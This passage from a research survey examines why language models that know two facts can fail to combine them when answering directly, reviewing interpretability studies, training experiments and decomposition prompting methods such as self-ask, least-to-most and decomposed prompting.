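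The strong reading does not hold for newer models. The gap fell by 33 percentage points in Llama 3 and by 25 in OLMo 2, on the same examples and prompts. The weak reading still fits the evidence from open models. Llama 3 at 405 billion parameters failed on 39 percent of the multi-hop questions whose component facts it knew, and the open models that Detkov and colleagues tested a year later also failed on a large share of such questions.

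These results don't show whether the difference comes from GPT-3 or from the 2022 questions. Press and colleagues asked full questions about celebrities, many of which allowed shortcuts, while Khandelwal and Pavlick used bare input-output pairs and mostly different tasks. Testing the newer model families on the 2022 questions, one model size at a time, would separate the two explanations.

Size also explains less of the gap than a comparison of small and large models suggests, because training can change the gap between models of nearly the same size. Yu and colleagues compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that reliably recalled 88 to 90 percent of the dates they were asked about. The models had very different failure rates on questions about which of two events came first, counting only questions for which the model firmly knew both dates.

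| Model | Training after pretraining | Failures | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for answers that a checker confirms | 0% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewards based on human preferences | 12% | 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 47% | 19 |

There are few questions, but a difference as large as the one between Qwen3 and DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepHermes-3 started from a different base model, so its training method may not be the cause. A failure rate of 47 percent is also close to what a model would get by guessing between two events.

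Yu and colleagues therefore kept the base model the same, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on composed questions and rewarding correct answers. Its failure rate on questions with four facts fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, depending on the version of the training, while its reliability on single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to longer questions left out of the training. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at composing without getting larger or learning many new facts. When a new generation of models has a smaller gap than the last, better training is therefore as plausible an explanation as larger size.

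### GPT-6 Astra

The most recent results suggest a large improvement in direct answering by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and ran each at least 20 times on both Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed the models to give the final answer at once, and according to OpenAI's interface, neither used any reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

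Four of the questions are graded versions of the same question, which asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the versions differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
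| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are accuracies over repeated attempts at the same question, not conditional gaps, because Subramani did not test the single facts separately. The drop at the last step of the ladder is close to a conditional gap, however. The final version adds only the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, which Astra almost certainly knows, but Astra's accuracy fell from 62 to 20 percent. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain that drop.

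Subramani estimates that Astra can handle questions with about four or five hops if some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He calls the study unsystematic, and he picked the published examples partly because Sol did badly on them. He also says Astra may have answered some questions without going through every step. He made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

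*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a similar result from a larger test, with 1,000 questions of a task called n-hop lookup, also without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent correctly and Astra 100 percent, including questions with ten hops. If the prompt contains the links to follow, as the task's name suggests, the result is little evidence of how well these models combine facts from memory, which is where the open models struggled most.

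The improvement fits an earlier paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which found that frontier models answered two-hop questions better with a chain of thought than without one, but that the difference might be shrinking.

Whether Astra is evidence about scale depends on what changed. Subramani suspects a looped design, in which the network passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once and so gets another chance to look up a fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that such a design helped small models combine facts in ways they had not been trained on. But Raschka notes that the claim about Astra's design rests on a press report, which may have misunderstood the technique, and that a larger model could also do more of its work without writing it out. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the change to Astra being more intelligent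 in general, but he finds this explanation empty because it leaves out how the model manages the extra steps.

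## Why a model that knows both facts can miss the answer

When a model answers directly, it has to find the bridge entity and look up a fact about it in one forward pass, a single run through the model's layers, before it writes the first word of its answer. Researchers have studied where this process fails by reading the internal states of existing models and by training other models on invented facts, so they know exactly what those models have seen. Most of the evidence suggests that the failure is in the second step, looking up the fact about the bridge entity.

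### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called the token's internal representation, and each layer updates these lists. A layer can copy information from earlier tokens and add information from its own parameters. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for each possible next token.

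Take the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model should complete with "Yoko Ono". The bridge entity is John Lennon. Once the model has processed the word "Imagine", it has everything it needs to identify him. It then has to pass this result to the last word, "is", and look up his spouse there. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so if the model identifies Lennon in layer 12, only the layers after 12 can look up a fact about him.

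Researchers can follow these steps with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's state into words the same way the model converts its last layer's state. If "Lennon" ranks high in the middle layers and "Yoko" in the last ones, the model probably took both steps. The logit lens is approximate, because a layer can hold information in a form that this conversion misses.

### Looking up the second fact too late

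The earlier explanation of the gap is about timing. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built two-hop prompts from Wikidata and removed those that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer". They then compared prompts the model completed correctly with prompts it got wrong despite answering both hops correctly on their own.

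To read the internal states, they mainly used a method that can detect entities in early layers, where the logit lens often misses them. They copied the state for "Imagine" into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the entity represented in that state. If the model described John Lennon, the state contained information about him.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly. The correct answer first became readable at layer 13.5 when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the correct answer became readable only 40 percent of the time, at layer 17.2 on average.

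Biran and colleagues concluded that a model can identify the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored mostly in layers the model has already passed, the remaining layers cannot supply it. When a prompt names Lennon directly, the lookup can start in the first layer, which avoids the problem.

"Hopping Too Late" used back-patching to test whether models fail because they resolve the first hop too late to complete the second. This method runs a prompt, records a token's state at a later layer, and runs the prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer, so that it passes through the layers in between again. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token.

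These are best-case figures because Biran and colleagues counted a case as rescued if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. The extra processing might also help for reasons unrelated to where the model stores its facts. The delay is also inconsistent across models, since the bridge entity appeared later in the failures in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two.

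Their data suggest that finding the bridge entity is usually not the problem. Depending on the model, it was readable in 41 to 78 percent of failures and 46 to 75 percent of successes.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tests the timing account more directly. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts in stages, training only the lower layers on first-hop facts and only higher layers on second-hop facts. This put each second-hop fact where the model could look it up after completing the first hop, but the model still answered two-hop questions no better than chance. The staged training also weakened its recall of single facts, which complicates the result, but storing the facts in the right order was evidently not enough. The researchers also note that if order were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the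 right order by luck.

The number of layers limits how many hops a model can take in one pass. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

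### Facts that the model has only seen on their own

A newer explanation is about what the upper layers learn in training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 single facts about invented entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop examples built from 38,000 of these facts. The network saw the other 2,000 only as single facts.

The researchers then tested the network on new two-hop questions. In the table, "composed" facts had also appeared in two-hop training examples, and "single" facts had not. The last column gives results for a modified design, the looped network.

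| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | 100% | 100% |
| Single | Composed | Over 80% | 97% |
| Composed | Single | Near 0% | 97% |
| Single | Single | Near 0% | 84% |

The standard network had learned all the single facts, but it could use a fact for the second hop only if that fact had been part of two-hop examples in training. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had reported a similar result. When the training examples never used certain facts for the second hop, the model failed on questions that needed them there, even though it had seen those facts in other roles.

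Logit lens results suggest that a model can miss the answer because training on single facts never teaches its top layers to look anything up. For a single fact, the lower layers do the whole lookup, and the top layers only convert the result into a word. In a two-hop question, however, the bridge entity was clearly readable by layer 5 and the answer emerged in layers 6 to 8, so the second lookup takes place in the top three layers.

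Two further experiments support this. In the first, accuracy barely changed when the researchers stopped the top three layers from reading the subject of a single fact, but fell to almost zero when they stopped the same layers from reading the bridge entity in a two-hop question. In the second, they gave the top layers extra training on the 2,000 facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The network then did much better on the two types of question it had failed.

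### The patching test and the looped network

The network might also have failed because facts learned on their own produced a poor representation of the bridge entity. The researchers tested this by patching, which in the Lennon example would mean replacing the state for "the performer of Imagine" with the state for "the father of Sean Lennon" from a different prompt. If the network still answers "Yoko Ono", the two states are interchangeable.

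Early in training, these swaps usually led to a wrong answer. Later they led to correct answers, first for facts that had appeared in two-hop examples and then also for facts that the network had seen only on their own. For each kind of fact, accuracy on questions that used it for the first hop rose at about the same time as the swaps began to succeed. By the end of training, even a fact learned on its own produced a usable bridge entity, so the failure occurs in the second lookup.

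The proposed remedy is to run the lower four layers twice instead of having four separate upper layers, so that the second hop uses the same layers that learned to look up single facts. As the table shows, this looped network could answer the questions the standard one failed. For questions with two single facts, an appendix gives about 60 percent instead of 84, possibly because it describes a smaller version. On real facts from Wikidata, a looped network scored 79 percent when only the second fact was single and 66 percent when both were.

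But looping does not always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used only two or four two-hop examples per single fact, compared with 7.2 in the earlier experiment. Their plain looped network correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of questions about entities that had never appeared in two-hop examples.

Zhang and Chen then added a step between the two runs that converts the bridge entity back into the form it has when it enters the network as a word. With this step, two of their three designs answered almost every such question correctly. When they passed on the internal state unconverted, accuracy stayed at about 3 percent or below, even though the network had identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9 percent of the questions.

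This result fits a hypothesis from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. When a model learns that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, training shapes its representation of Lennon to produce his name as output. To look up his spouse, the model needs a representation of Lennon that works as input, and the two may differ. If they do, the model can identify Lennon but fail to use that result to find his spouse.

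The success of Zhang and Chen's designs also depended on the training method. The near-perfect scores came from training the network to predict only the final answer, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict every token. When trained to predict every token, their best design peaked at 78 percent accuracy on average and ended at 49 percent. During the decline, the network could still recall both facts, but errors arose in the second hop for reasons Zhang and Chen do not know.

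### Invented people

The experiments with invented symbols leave open whether the same limit applies to ordinary sentences. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* uses short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's closest friend.

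The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the biographies, so the models could learn every individual fact. For one group of people, they added training text that combined two facts. People in the other group never appeared in that text, even as someone's friend or enemy. For this second group, the models answered about 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1 percent of two-hop questions.

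For the exposed group, accuracy on two-hop questions depended on what the added text looked like.

| Added training text about the exposed group | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that do not name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database entries | 76% | 1% |

Text that spells out the bridge entity teaches a model less than one might expect, as the first row shows. When a sentence names the friend, the model can predict the birthday from that name, so it never has to work out who the friend is, as it must when answering directly.

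The added text had already combined facts about these people, so the models may have scored 76 percent by remembering what they had read rather than by learning a general skill. The researchers think the models learned associations about particular people. Accuracy on three-hop questions supports this, since it stayed at 1 or 2 percent for both groups.

### Invented facts in larger models

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* extends the question to models already trained on large amounts of real text. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o invented facts about who is married to whom and where each spouse was born. The training also included two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the 693 invented couples. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about the other 243.

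All four models did well with a chain of thought, but their direct answers were no better than chance. The models had seen each fact about the 243 couples only in isolation, just as the small GPT-2 models had with the facts about the unexposed people.

The result changed when one of the two facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created her favorite language. The model had to recall by itself that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it correctly answered more than 99 percent of questions about the invented facts, about 65 percent of those about the real facts, and about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. It therefore correctly answered roughly three in ten of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts.

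Because the people were invented, the answers could not have appeared in the model's training data. This is good evidence that a language model can combine two separately learned facts in one forward pass, at least some of the time.

The researchers found the contrast between invented and real facts surprising and did not explain it. Prior exposure may be the reason, though the experiment did not test this. Scala is a real language, so ordinary text may mention its creator in sentences that describe the language without naming it. The second fact would then have appeared in composed form and only the first would be new, a combination the standard eight-layer network could also handle.

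The models also had some success with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, although the shared document may have created a shortcut.

### Correct answers without a detectable bridge entity

A model sometimes seems to reach the right answer without using the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using questions for which it knew each fact separately. When the model had to find the opposite of a word and translate it into Spanish, the lens clearly showed the English opposite in the middle layers. When it had to go from a film to its director's birth year, the lens could not detect the director, even when the model answered correctly.

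Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing. In 82 percent of examples, the signal for the intermediate result was either very weak or strong, so most examples clearly fit one pattern or the other. How often the model showed compositional processing on a task was only weakly related to its accuracy on that task (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect relationship).

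The arrangement of words inside the model better predicted whether it would answer directly. Each word starts as a point in a high-dimensional space. For some tasks, roughly the same shift in this space leads from each question's starting point to its answer. The closer a task came to this pattern, the more likely the model was to answer directly (r² = 0.65). A model may therefore treat "birth year of the film's director" as a single relation, like "capital of the country".

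The logit lens detects only some of the information in a layer, so the model may have identified the director even though the lens showed no signal. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second reading method and with experiments that changed the internal states, which makes it less likely that the lens missed the bridge entity. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model combined two facts, even if it knows both.

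### From small models to frontier models

The experiments with small models show that a model can know both facts and still fail to answer directly, and that training on examples that combine facts can enable it to succeed. Researchers could establish this because they controlled all the training data. For frontier models, nobody outside the companies that build them can check which facts were combined in the training data.

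Real text may give a model more exposure to composed facts than the experiments did, or less. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites earlier work in which small networks learned to answer new two-hop questions only when the training data contained more than about 5.4 composed examples per single fact. The facts behind Ho and colleagues' test questions provide only about 0.5. But that is one test set, and web text may state composed facts about famous people and places far more often.

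The effect of model size is also uncertain. The gap for unexposed people was no smaller in a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters than in one with 124 million, but both are tiny by current standards. Some weaknesses of small models disappear in larger ones. For example, the models in *Physics of Language Models* had difficulty combining two facts from the prompt, but larger models do not.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns that tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to combine facts. A model may fail on invented facts because of how researchers taught them, and it may succeed on real facts because it has already read the answer. Similarly, even if the unconfirmed reports that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design are right, looping may not explain its improvement, since Zhang and Chen's plain looped network almost never combined facts about unexposed entities.

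### Writing the bridge entity down

A model that writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers does not have to do both lookups in one pass. Lennon's name is now in the text the model reads to produce the next word, so the second lookup can start in the first layer, even if the model identified him only in a late layer of an earlier pass. The name also has the same form as in the sentences from which the model learned about his spouse. Finding the spouse is then a single-fact question, which the model can answer even if it has never seen that fact in a two-hop example.

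This explains why GPT-4o and the three smaller models needed a chain of thought to combine the invented facts about couples. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also cites an experiment with the same kind of symbolic data, in which training a model to write out the steps raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent, even on questions whose two facts had appeared only on their own. The looped network reached 84 percent on such questions.

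Writing down the bridge entity helps only if the model picks the right one. If it writes "Paul McCartney" by mistake, it will look up the wrong spouse.

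## Three ways to decompose a question: self-ask, least-to-most and decomposed prompting

A model that has to ask and answer "Who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*?" will write down the bridge entity along the way. Three prompting methods from 2022, called self-ask, least-to-most and decomposed prompting, rely on this. None of them changes the model itself. They use few-shot prompts, which place a few solved examples before the new question so that the model continues in the same pattern. The methods differ mainly in when the model writes the sub-questions and in how many calls they need. (A call means sending one prompt to a model and getting its text back.)

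### Self-ask

Self-ask, which Press and colleagues proposed, needs only one call. Each example in the prompt contains a multi-hop question, follow-up questions with their answers, and then the final answer. Given the Temple question after these examples, the model continues as follows.

1. It writes that the question needs follow-up questions.
2. It asks who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*.
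3. It answers "Shirley Temple".
4. It asks which government position Shirley Temple held.
5. It answers "chief of protocol of the United States".
6. It stops asking and gives this as the answer to the original question.

The model writes all of this as one text, so at every step it can read the examples, the original question and its own earlier answers. This is how it can name Shirley Temple in the question in step 4. On a combining question, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, both dates would already be in the text by the last step, where the model would compare them.

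Smaller models may not start this pattern by themselves. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* re-ran self-ask on two Llama models and added the line "Are follow up questions needed here: Yes." to the prompt, so the model only had to continue with the first follow-up question. Press and colleagues had recommended this for models smaller than Davinci, the largest GPT-3.

A search engine can supply the answers in steps 3 and 5. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) describes self-ask using Google Search this way. The surrounding program stops the model after each follow-up question, runs the search, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue.

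Their example, a question about which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity comes from, shows why a single search may not be enough. Searching for the question brings up the Wikipedia article about the ride, which does not say where it was made. The model first has to learn that the manufacturer is Mack Rides, then search for that company to find the answer, Germany.

*IterCOMP* (2026) credits self-ask with substantial gains in compositional reasoning, and Alazraki and colleagues write that it greatly reduced the compositionality gap on several tests, including Bamboogle. But when they tried it on AgentCoMa, their own test of everyday knowledge and arithmetic, the average gap across 16 models was 27 points with self-ask and 29 with a chain of thought. A chain of thought already lets a model list the electrical tools before adding them up, which may be why explicit follow-up questions changed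 so little.

The re-run in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* used the original prompt with four examples and gave the models retrieved text to answer from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions from each test set. 2WikiMultiHopQA is the test set by Ho and colleagues.

| Test | Llama model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Self-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8 billion | 67 | 76 | 57 |
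| HotpotQA | 70 billion | 78 | 80 | 70 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 8 billion | 31 | 53 | 42 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 70 billion | 49 | 56 | 59 |
| MuSiQue | 8 billion | 24 | 37 | 25 |
| MuSiQue | 70 billion | 35 | 38 | 47 |

Self-ask did better than the chain-of-thought prompt only with the larger model, on two of the three tests, and on HotpotQA it did worse than direct answering. This chain-of-thought prompt is itself a form of decomposition, so the results are weak evidence of how self-ask compares with free-form reasoning.

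The comparison may also be unfair to self-ask. Its four examples have no accompanying text, while each test question came with about 10,000 tokens of text. A model that imitates the examples closely may answer the follow-up questions from memory instead of using the text.

Self-ask has no built-in way to recover from a wrong sub-answer. Suppose the model answers step 3 with Janet Waldo, who played Corliss Archer on the radio. It will probably then generate a follow-up question about which government position Janet Waldo held, and either fail to answer it or make up a position. The model could detect the mistake, since the original question is still in the context and implies that the woman held such a position, but the procedure doesn't require it to go back.

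### Least-to-most prompting

In least-to-most prompting, the model lists all the subquestions before answering any of them. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the name from educational psychology, where it means helping a student learn a skill through a progressive series of prompts. The method has two stages, each normally with its own few-shot prompt.

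1. **Decomposition.** The model receives examples of problems split into simpler ones, followed by the new problem. It writes a list of sub-problems.
2. **Solving.** The model receives examples of solved problems, any sub-problems it has already answered, with their answers, and the next sub-problem. A program repeats this step until the list is finished. The last item is always the original problem, and the model's answer to it is the final answer.

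Applied to the Temple question, this takes three calls.

| Call | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examples of decomposition and the Temple question | Who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*? |
| 2 | Examples of answers and this sub-question | Shirley Temple |
| 3 | The same examples, the sub-question with its answer, and the Temple question | Chief of protocol of the United States |

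The third call repeats the full two-hop question with the bridge entity now in the prompt, so the plan doesn't need a separate sub-question for the last hop. For a combining question, the plan would include a sub-question for each of the two dates, and the model would compare them in the last call.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model using the method could solve problems harder than the examples in its prompt. They used word lists, commands and mathematics problems, but not multi-hop questions about facts. Their main model was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.

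In the word-list task, the model joins the last letters of the words, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The plan is a series of growing lists, such as "think, machine" and then "think, machine, learning". One example in the solving prompt works out "ke" for the two-word list, and a second adds "g" to that answer. A chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison had the same two lists but worked out each answer from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues tested 500 lists of each length.

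| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 84% | 69% | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Least-to-most | 94% | 88% | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Least-to-most also loses accuracy on longer lists, but no faster than expected from the extra steps. If each word after the first carries the same independent risk of error, its results imply a risk of 2 to 3 percent per word at every list length. For chain of thought, the implied risk rises from about 6 percent in the shortest lists to about 10 percent in the longest. Better examples helped chain of thought only a little, with eight of them bringing its accuracy on 12-word lists to 38 percent.

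The remaining errors were mostly in joining the letters. Zhou and colleagues looked at 20 failures on 12-word lists and found such errors in 19 and a misread last letter in only one. For example, after correctly reaching "dte" for three words, the model failed to append the "w" of "blew" and wrote "dte" again.

SCAN requires a model to translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions, here one jump and three looks. Its hardest version tests models on longer action sequences than those in the training data. With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 translated 99.7 percent of these commands correctly, compared with 16.2 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. Two other GPT-3 models reached 76 and 61 percent with least-to-most prompting and at most 6 percent without it.

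Both methods used the same 14 examples of translated commands, and least-to-most added eight examples of how to split a command, so there is good evidence that the splitting made the difference. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover everything the commands can mean, and the wording of a command makes it clear how to split it. The model therefore did not have to work out which sub-problems would be useful, as it often must for an ordinary question.

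Even with these examples, code-davinci-002 mistranslated 13 commands. In seven, it treated "after" as "and", so it translated both parts correctly but put them in the wrong order. In the other six, it mistranslated "twice" or "thrice" following "around".

The gains in mathematics were smaller. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from about 61 percent with a chain of thought to 62 percent with least-to-most, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from problems that take at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39 to 45 percent. On two-step problems, accuracy fell from 77 to 75 percent. For this test, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages into one call, with a single example that gives the plan before the calculation.

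The method did better on numerical questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension test. Accuracy rose from 60 to 73 percent on passages about football and from 75 to 82 percent on other passages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that most DROP questions are easy to decompose.

Zhou and colleagues see decomposition as the main weakness of least-to-most prompting. When they split the GSM8K problems that the model had failed by hand, it could solve almost all of them. But a person who splits a problem correctly has usually worked out how to solve it, so a handwritten plan may contain much of the solution. They also found that a prompt with mathematics examples did not teach a model to decompose a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which mentions neither of the dates that one would need to compare. Each kind of question may therefore need its own examples.

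### Decomposed prompting

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) organizes a task like a program that calls functions from a library. A model called the decomposer writes one sub-task at a time and names a handler for it. The handler may be a model with its own few-shot prompt, a search engine, a calculator, or another decomposer. An ordinary program, the controller, passes the sub-task to the handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt. When the decomposer writes that no sub-tasks remain, the controller returns the last answer.

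A simple version with one handler for single-hop questions takes five calls to answer the Temple question.

| Call | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decomposer | Examples of decomposition and the Temple question | Who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*? |
| 2. Handler | Examples of single-hop questions and this sub-question | Shirley Temple |
| 3. Decomposer | The same as in call 1, plus the first sub-question and its answer | Which government position did Shirley Temple hold? |
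| 4. Handler | Examples of single-hop questions and the new sub-question | Chief of protocol of the United States |
| 5. Decomposer | The same as in call 3, plus the second sub-question and its answer | A marker that no questions remain |

Khot and colleagues write the result as a sequence of triples, ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)), where f is the handler, Q the sub-question and A its answer. Aₖ is the final answer. The Temple question has two triples, both with the same handler.

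A question that combines earlier answers needs another triple, because the controller returns only the last answer. For example, after finding the dates of the telephone's invention and the first flight, the decomposer has to send a handler another sub-question to determine which is earlier. The decomposer can also refer to an earlier answer by number, and when a sub-question has a list of answers, it can repeat a sub-task for each one.

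The first test, letter concatenation, was similar to Zhou and colleagues' word-list task but could use letters at any position. Taking the fourth letters of "Herbert Alexander Simon", for example, gives "b x o". One handler splits the text into words, another finds the letter in each word, and a third joins the letters. GPT-3 was bad at finding a letter by its position, so Khot and colleagues decomposed that step too. The model first lists the letters with their positions and then picks one from the list.

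The examples covered the first, fourth and last letters of three-word names, and the test asked for the third letter in names of up to five words. Decomposed prompting kept its accuracy close to 100 percent as the names got longer, while chain of thought and least-to-most did worse.

Khot and colleagues also wrote the whole procedure, including the list of letters, into a single chain-of-thought prompt. This version did worse too, so they attribute the advantage of decomposed prompting to its separate prompts. The advantage may also come from the handlers having more examples. One published set has 21 short examples across five prompts, compared with three long ones in the single prompt.

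The few errors were all in the handlers. In one case, a handler gave "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", although the list it was given had "n" in that position. In another, the handler joined the correct letters but left out the spaces.

**List reversal.** The second test used a weaker GPT-3 model to reverse lists of words, with a decomposer that calls itself. The decomposer splits a list in half, reverses each half and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. It splits any half with more than three items again, and the model reverses the shorter pieces with a chain of thought. For "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", the reversed halves are "glasses, newspaper" and "bottle, laptop", and joining them gives "bottle, laptop, glasses, newspaper".

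This worked on lists longer than those in the examples, whereas ordinary chain of thought failed on them. Writing the whole recursive procedure into a single chain of thought also failed. Khot and colleagues say the prompt became too long and convoluted.

They tried a second way of splitting, in which the model sets aside the first item, reverses the rest and adds that item at the end. This was more accurate on longer lists. They do not explain why, but removing one item is simpler than finding the middle of a list, which in their prompt requires counting the items, dividing by two and rounding down.

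When a list is reversed by repeated halving, the depth of the recursion grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the length, because every half needs its own call. Khot and colleagues say the number of calls itself grows logarithmically, compared with linear growth for taking one item at a time. For a list of 10 items, halving uses the reversal prompt seven times and taking one item at a time uses it eight times. For 100 items, the numbers are 71 and 98.

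Halving a list can reduce the running time much more than the number of calls, because the two halves can be reversed in parallel. A list of 100 items then takes seven rounds of reversal, compared with 98 when each round has to wait for the next shorter list.

**Questions about a long text.** Khot and colleagues then tested decomposed prompting on CommaQA, a set of multi-hop questions about invented films, people and awards. The decomposer doesn't receive the text, and the handlers use it to answer single-hop questions. Decomposed prompting was more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, and using separate handlers for different types of question raised accuracy slightly further.

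An example from CommaQA also shows how an incomplete sub-answer affects the final answer. To find the awards won by films whose writers were born in 1933, the handler had to list the three films that one of these people had written. It named only two, so the final answer was missing an award. Later steps could not have recovered the award, because no later sub-question mentioned the missing film.

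For open-domain questions, which come without a supplied text, the handler searches Wikipedia paragraphs and returns an answer along with the paragraphs it found. After the last search, another handler uses all the paragraphs to answer the original question. On the Temple question, it could use the paragraphs about Shirley Temple's career instead of relying only on the earlier sub-answer.

Khot and colleagues tested this on 300 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. It did better than a single search with the original question for both main models, Codex (a version of GPT-3) and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, except on HotpotQA with Codex, where the two methods scored about the same.

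The decomposer was always a model of GPT-3's size, even when a smaller model answered the questions, because only the large models reliably followed the required format. A misspelled handler name, for example, can stop the whole procedure even if the sub-question is good.

One of the largest reported gains came from changing how the final answer was extracted, not from splitting the question. Khot and colleagues had GPT-3 solve math word problems with a chain of thought, then used a second call to extract the final number. This call replaced a program that searched for the words "answer is", which the model did not always write. The change raised the score from 36 to 51 percent on GSM8K and from 78 to 95 percent on MultiArith. A comparison of prompting methods can therefore be misleading if only one of them uses a model to extract its answers.

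### Planning ahead or asking one question at a time

Writing the whole plan first makes it possible to check the sub-questions before answering them and to see which are independent. A program could look up the dates of the telephone and the first flight at the same time, although the original least-to-most prompting answers sub-questions in order. *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (2026) compares its document-search system's way of splitting queries to least-to-most prompting.

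Asking one question at a time lets the model respond to what it has found. If a search turns up two actresses who played Corliss Archer, the model can next ask which of them was in *Kiss and Tell*, which a fixed plan wouldn't allow. The model also doesn't have to know the number of hops in advance, but it has to recognize when to stop. *Hierarchical Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model with Rethink for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2024) borrows its prompt design from least-to-most but generates only one sub-question per round. A separate component decides after each round whether the system can answer the original question.

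A plan can also leave blanks for answers that the model does not have yet. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* has the model write a short database query before it answers. For the Temple question, the query would contain two conditions, that some person x played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* and that x held position y. The model then finds x and y in the supplied text, all in one call.

This prompt was more accurate than self-ask in five of the six comparisons, by an average of 6.7 points, and 3 points less accurate in the sixth. That result favours planning ahead, but the query notation may have helped for other reasons. Some of the retrieved text described how entities are related, and these descriptions closely resemble the lines of such a query.

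A system that has to search for its facts can plan its sub-questions in advance, but it can't run the second search until it has the first answer. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has the model write one sentence of reasoning, searches with that sentence, and repeats. With GPT-3 and a limit of 15 paragraphs, this found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search with the original question, depending on the test. The result supports searching step by step, but it doesn't show that the model should also write its sub-questions step by step, since a plan with blanks for earlier answers would allow the same searches.

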